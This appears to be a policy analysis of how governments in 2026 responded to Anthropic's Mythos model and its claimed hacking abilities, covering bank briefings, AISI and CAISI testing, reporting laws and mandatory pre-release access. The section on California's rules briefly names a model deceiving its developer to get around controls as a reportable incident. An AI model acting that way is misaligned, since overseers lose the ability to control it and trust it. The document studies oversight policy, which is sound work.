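Anthropic briefed senior US officials before it announced its Mythos model on 7 April, according to a source cited in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Axios names the cyber defence agency CISA and the Commerce Department among those briefed. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, later confirmed the briefings. As far as the public record shows, officials had only the company's account at this stage.

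On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to a meeting at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) says many of them were already in Washington for another meeting. Officials raised no specific threat to the banks, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). They told the banks to take Anthropic's Mythos model seriously and run it on their own systems to find weaknesses. Neither account mentions any government test of the model.

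On 10 April, the Bank of Canada met the country's main banks to discuss Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. Anthropic had presented the restriction on Mythos as its own decision, but Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that day that the company had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

**By 14 April**, the UK's AISI had published its test of Mythos (linked that day in Willison's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, 2026). The test gave officials everywhere independent evidence that Mythos was a real step up, at least against weakly defended networks. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI could report this within a week because it had early access and had run the same kinds of test on AI models since 2023. AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly,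 control access and keep thorough logs.

In mid-April, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Mythos dominated the discussions, although most European regulators had not been able to test it. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said no governance framework existed for such models. A European bank executive said the claim was serious if true, but that it was too early to know. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wanted the threat evaluated quickly. He also described the evidence dilemma and said that rules written too early can distort how the technology develops.

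On 21 April, Axios reported that CISA still had no access to Mythos, although banks and power companies look to the agency for advice. The National Security Agency was using Mythos, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff.

In May, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release (Insurance Journal, *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic also prepared to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies. Bailey, who chairs the FSB, had asked for the briefing, according to Business Today (2026).

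On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme for testing models. Warren wrote to Bessent on 3 June, complaining that after Mythos he had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access, while the administration was cutting bank examiners and CISA's staff. She asked him eight questions, including whether the Treasury had analysed the effect of the CISA cuts. She overlooked the new order, but at that point it consisted only of instructions and deadlines. Her argument about the cuts is stronger, because a warning is of little use to banks without staff to help them act on it.

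By July, CISA was using Mythos to scan government software for flaws, according to sources cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). At the end of August, Bailey warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He added, in a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the release of such models.

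### Whether the dispute with Anthropic mattered

The US government was in court with Anthropic throughout April. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after the two failed to agree on military use of its models. Anthropic feared the models would be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In the same week as the bank meeting, an appeals court declined to suspend the label for now.

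There is little sign that the dispute led officials to dismiss the report. The Treasury urged banks to use a product whose maker the Pentagon considered a risk, and even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used it. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the dispute. These sources were anonymous, but the officials' actions support their account.

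But the dispute doesn't make the officials' alarm independent evidence for Anthropic's claim, since they may have been relying on the company's own briefings.

### Which steps were worth taking anyway

In a June review, Epoch AI found good evidence that Mythos was a leap in developing exploits, but could not settle whether it was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Officials in April could not have known how either question would turn out, so it is fairest to judge each step by what it would have achieved if Anthropic had exaggerated. The judgements in the last column are rough.

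| Step | Main cost | Value if the claim had been exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the bank chiefs | Executives' time, with many already in town | Low, but little lost |
| Banks scanning their own systems | Staff time and computing | Fair, since even a weaker model finds some real flaws |
| Faster updates, tighter access, better logs | Moderate and continuing | High, since these stop other attackers too |
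| AISI's test | Specialist staff and computing | High, since it could have exposed the exaggeration |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent its clients a list of the defences that April, in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), and said that companies had long followed all of them. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that financial authorities have mostly strengthened their existing cyber rules instead of writing new ones for AI. That is a sensible response to a doubtful claim, because stronger rules remain useful even if the claim turns out to be wrong.

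Epoch's trend strengthens the case. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend, so a model on trend would have reached the same level around November, and banks would have needed the same repairs by then. Whether Anthropic's claim was true mostly affected how urgent these steps were.

If officials summoned bank chiefs to an urgent meeting after every impressive announcement, the banks would soon stop paying attention. Officials can reduce this risk by saying plainly how much of the announcement they have verified themselves.

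The government's most disruptive step came later and concerned newer models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the US and some of Anthropic's own staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Cyber Security News (2026) says the order followed concerns from Amazon executives and NSA reviewers that people might get around the models' safeguards. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days. Such an order takes the tool away from defenders as well as attackers, and it achieves almost nothing if the concern is mistaken, so it needs much stronger evidence than a meeting does.

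### What developers must report by law

No federal law required Anthropic to brief anyone before it announced Mythos. The EU and some American states have reporting rules, but their short deadlines mostly apply to incidents, where something has already gone wrong.

| Rules | Unexpected capability | Incident | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In a report by the time of release, and in updates within 5 business days of their completion | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
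| California's SB 53 | Only as part of risk summaries, at release and about every three months | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public at release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No separate duty to report one quickly | Within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU's rules come closest to covering a surprising test result. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks. A signatory must update the report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting those risks no longer holds, and a startling score could well be such a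 reason. It has five days to send the update, but they start only when it finishes writing it, so the AI Office may hear about the score much more than five days after the test. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model unexpectedly learning to break into banks does not count. The developer would have to mention this ability in a risk summary if it bore on catastrophic risk, but for a model used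 only inside the company, that summary might not be due for three months.

A law could require developers to notify a regulator within days of finding that they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Requiring them to report surprising results instead would work less well, because a developer could avoid the duty by forecasting a range so wide that few results would count as surprising. The regulator would also need the power to inspect test results, because even the first rule relies on developers being honest about what they can rule out.

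At the federal level, reporting remains voluntary. The ten practices that three US agencies published for incidents during training and testing include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September mainly covers controls and auditing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later.

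### Government testing in Britain and the United States

AISI and CAISI do similar work with very different resources. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A new CAISI director lost the job within days of starting in April, when officials most needed advice about Mythos, and the next resigned a few months later. The U.S. government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

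The two bodies also differ in what they publish. AISI's report on Mythos gave success rates, token budgets and the limits of its simulated networks, so regulators without access could use it. CAISI has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CAISI still issues general guidance, including the ten practices for incidents. An unpublished test may help the few officials who see it, but state governments and foreign central banks can't use it.

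In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to answer to it informally. Critics worry that officials could alter or soften the findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a closer connection could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Publishing each test's methods and results would be the best protection against interference, because outsiders could then check the official conclusions against them.

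AISI has better funding and publishes more, but it depends just as much on developers' goodwill. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Five months earlier, AISI's test of the first Mythos model had provided the best public evidence for Anthropic's own claims.

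### Should access be mandatory?

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest argument for mandatory access. Under a voluntary system, a developer can stop cooperating at any time, including when it expects a bad result or wants to release sooner. A government then loses its independent evidence when it may need it most. Senator Mark Warner argued in June for mandatory evaluation before release, according to The Next Web (2026). He cited a government exercise involving Mythos. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) reports that Mythos found weaknesses in highly sensitive systems during that exercise.

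The Trump administration chose a voluntary system. Under the June order, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. Trump had postponed the order for two weeks over concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

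Delay is a serious objection to requiring a licence for release, but a much weaker objection to requiring government access to models. A law could require developers to hand over a model some weeks before release and still let them decide whether to release it. The government would get its evidence, and a slow agency would not delay the release.

Developers may also fear what a government will do with its findings. After the June export order, which followed concerns from NSA reviewers and others, a company could reasonably worry that it would lose its product by cooperating with testers. The law could reduce this fear by separating the people who test from those who impose restrictions, and by letting the developer see and answer the findings first. It could not remove the fear entirely, because a government that learns of a grave danger will want to act on it.

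Access is also of little use without skilled staff. A centre with $10 million a year can't test every leading model thoroughly, and a rushed official test could give false reassurance. Governments could instead rely on private evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised "deep access" to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They have the skills, but OpenAI selected them and can choose not to renew the arrangement.

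Secrecy weakens both mandatory and voluntary testing. Under the June order, the NSA's director uses classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling anyone. The administration finalised the testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but had still not published it five weeks later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Agencies have good reason to hide test questions, which developers could train on, but much less reason to hide the rules.

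On balance, the case for mandatory access is strong if the law is narrow. The law should cover only the few most capable models, set a fixed time limit, require a public summary and provide enough money to do the tests properly. The case for a licence is weaker for now, because current tests often can't show whether a model is safe enough to approve.

### A sequence for an agency

An agency that receives a surprising report could work through these steps:

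1. **On the first day,** write down what the agency believed beforehand. Ask the developer for the harness, the budget, the excluded runs and the transcripts of the most important successes.
2. **In the first week,** take the steps that are cheap and useful even if the claim is false. Tell the recipients what the agency has checked and what it is taking on trust.
3. **At the same time,** ask for access, or ask a body such as AISI to run the test. The tasks should be new to the model. If the developer refuses, say so publicly.
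4. **Before the results arrive,** decide which result would justify each expensive step, and which would end it.
5. **When they arrive,** revise the belief and take only the steps that the evidence now supports. Give every restriction an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a fresh decision.
6. **Afterwards,** publish the methods, the result and the remaining doubts, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

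The same steps apply to a surprisingly reassuring report, except that the agency should ask mainly about refusals, weak harnesses and small budgets. Governments also issue reassurances, as the White House did on 3 December when it repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption would need to know which discoveries officials had examined, who had tested them and what finding would change the assessment.
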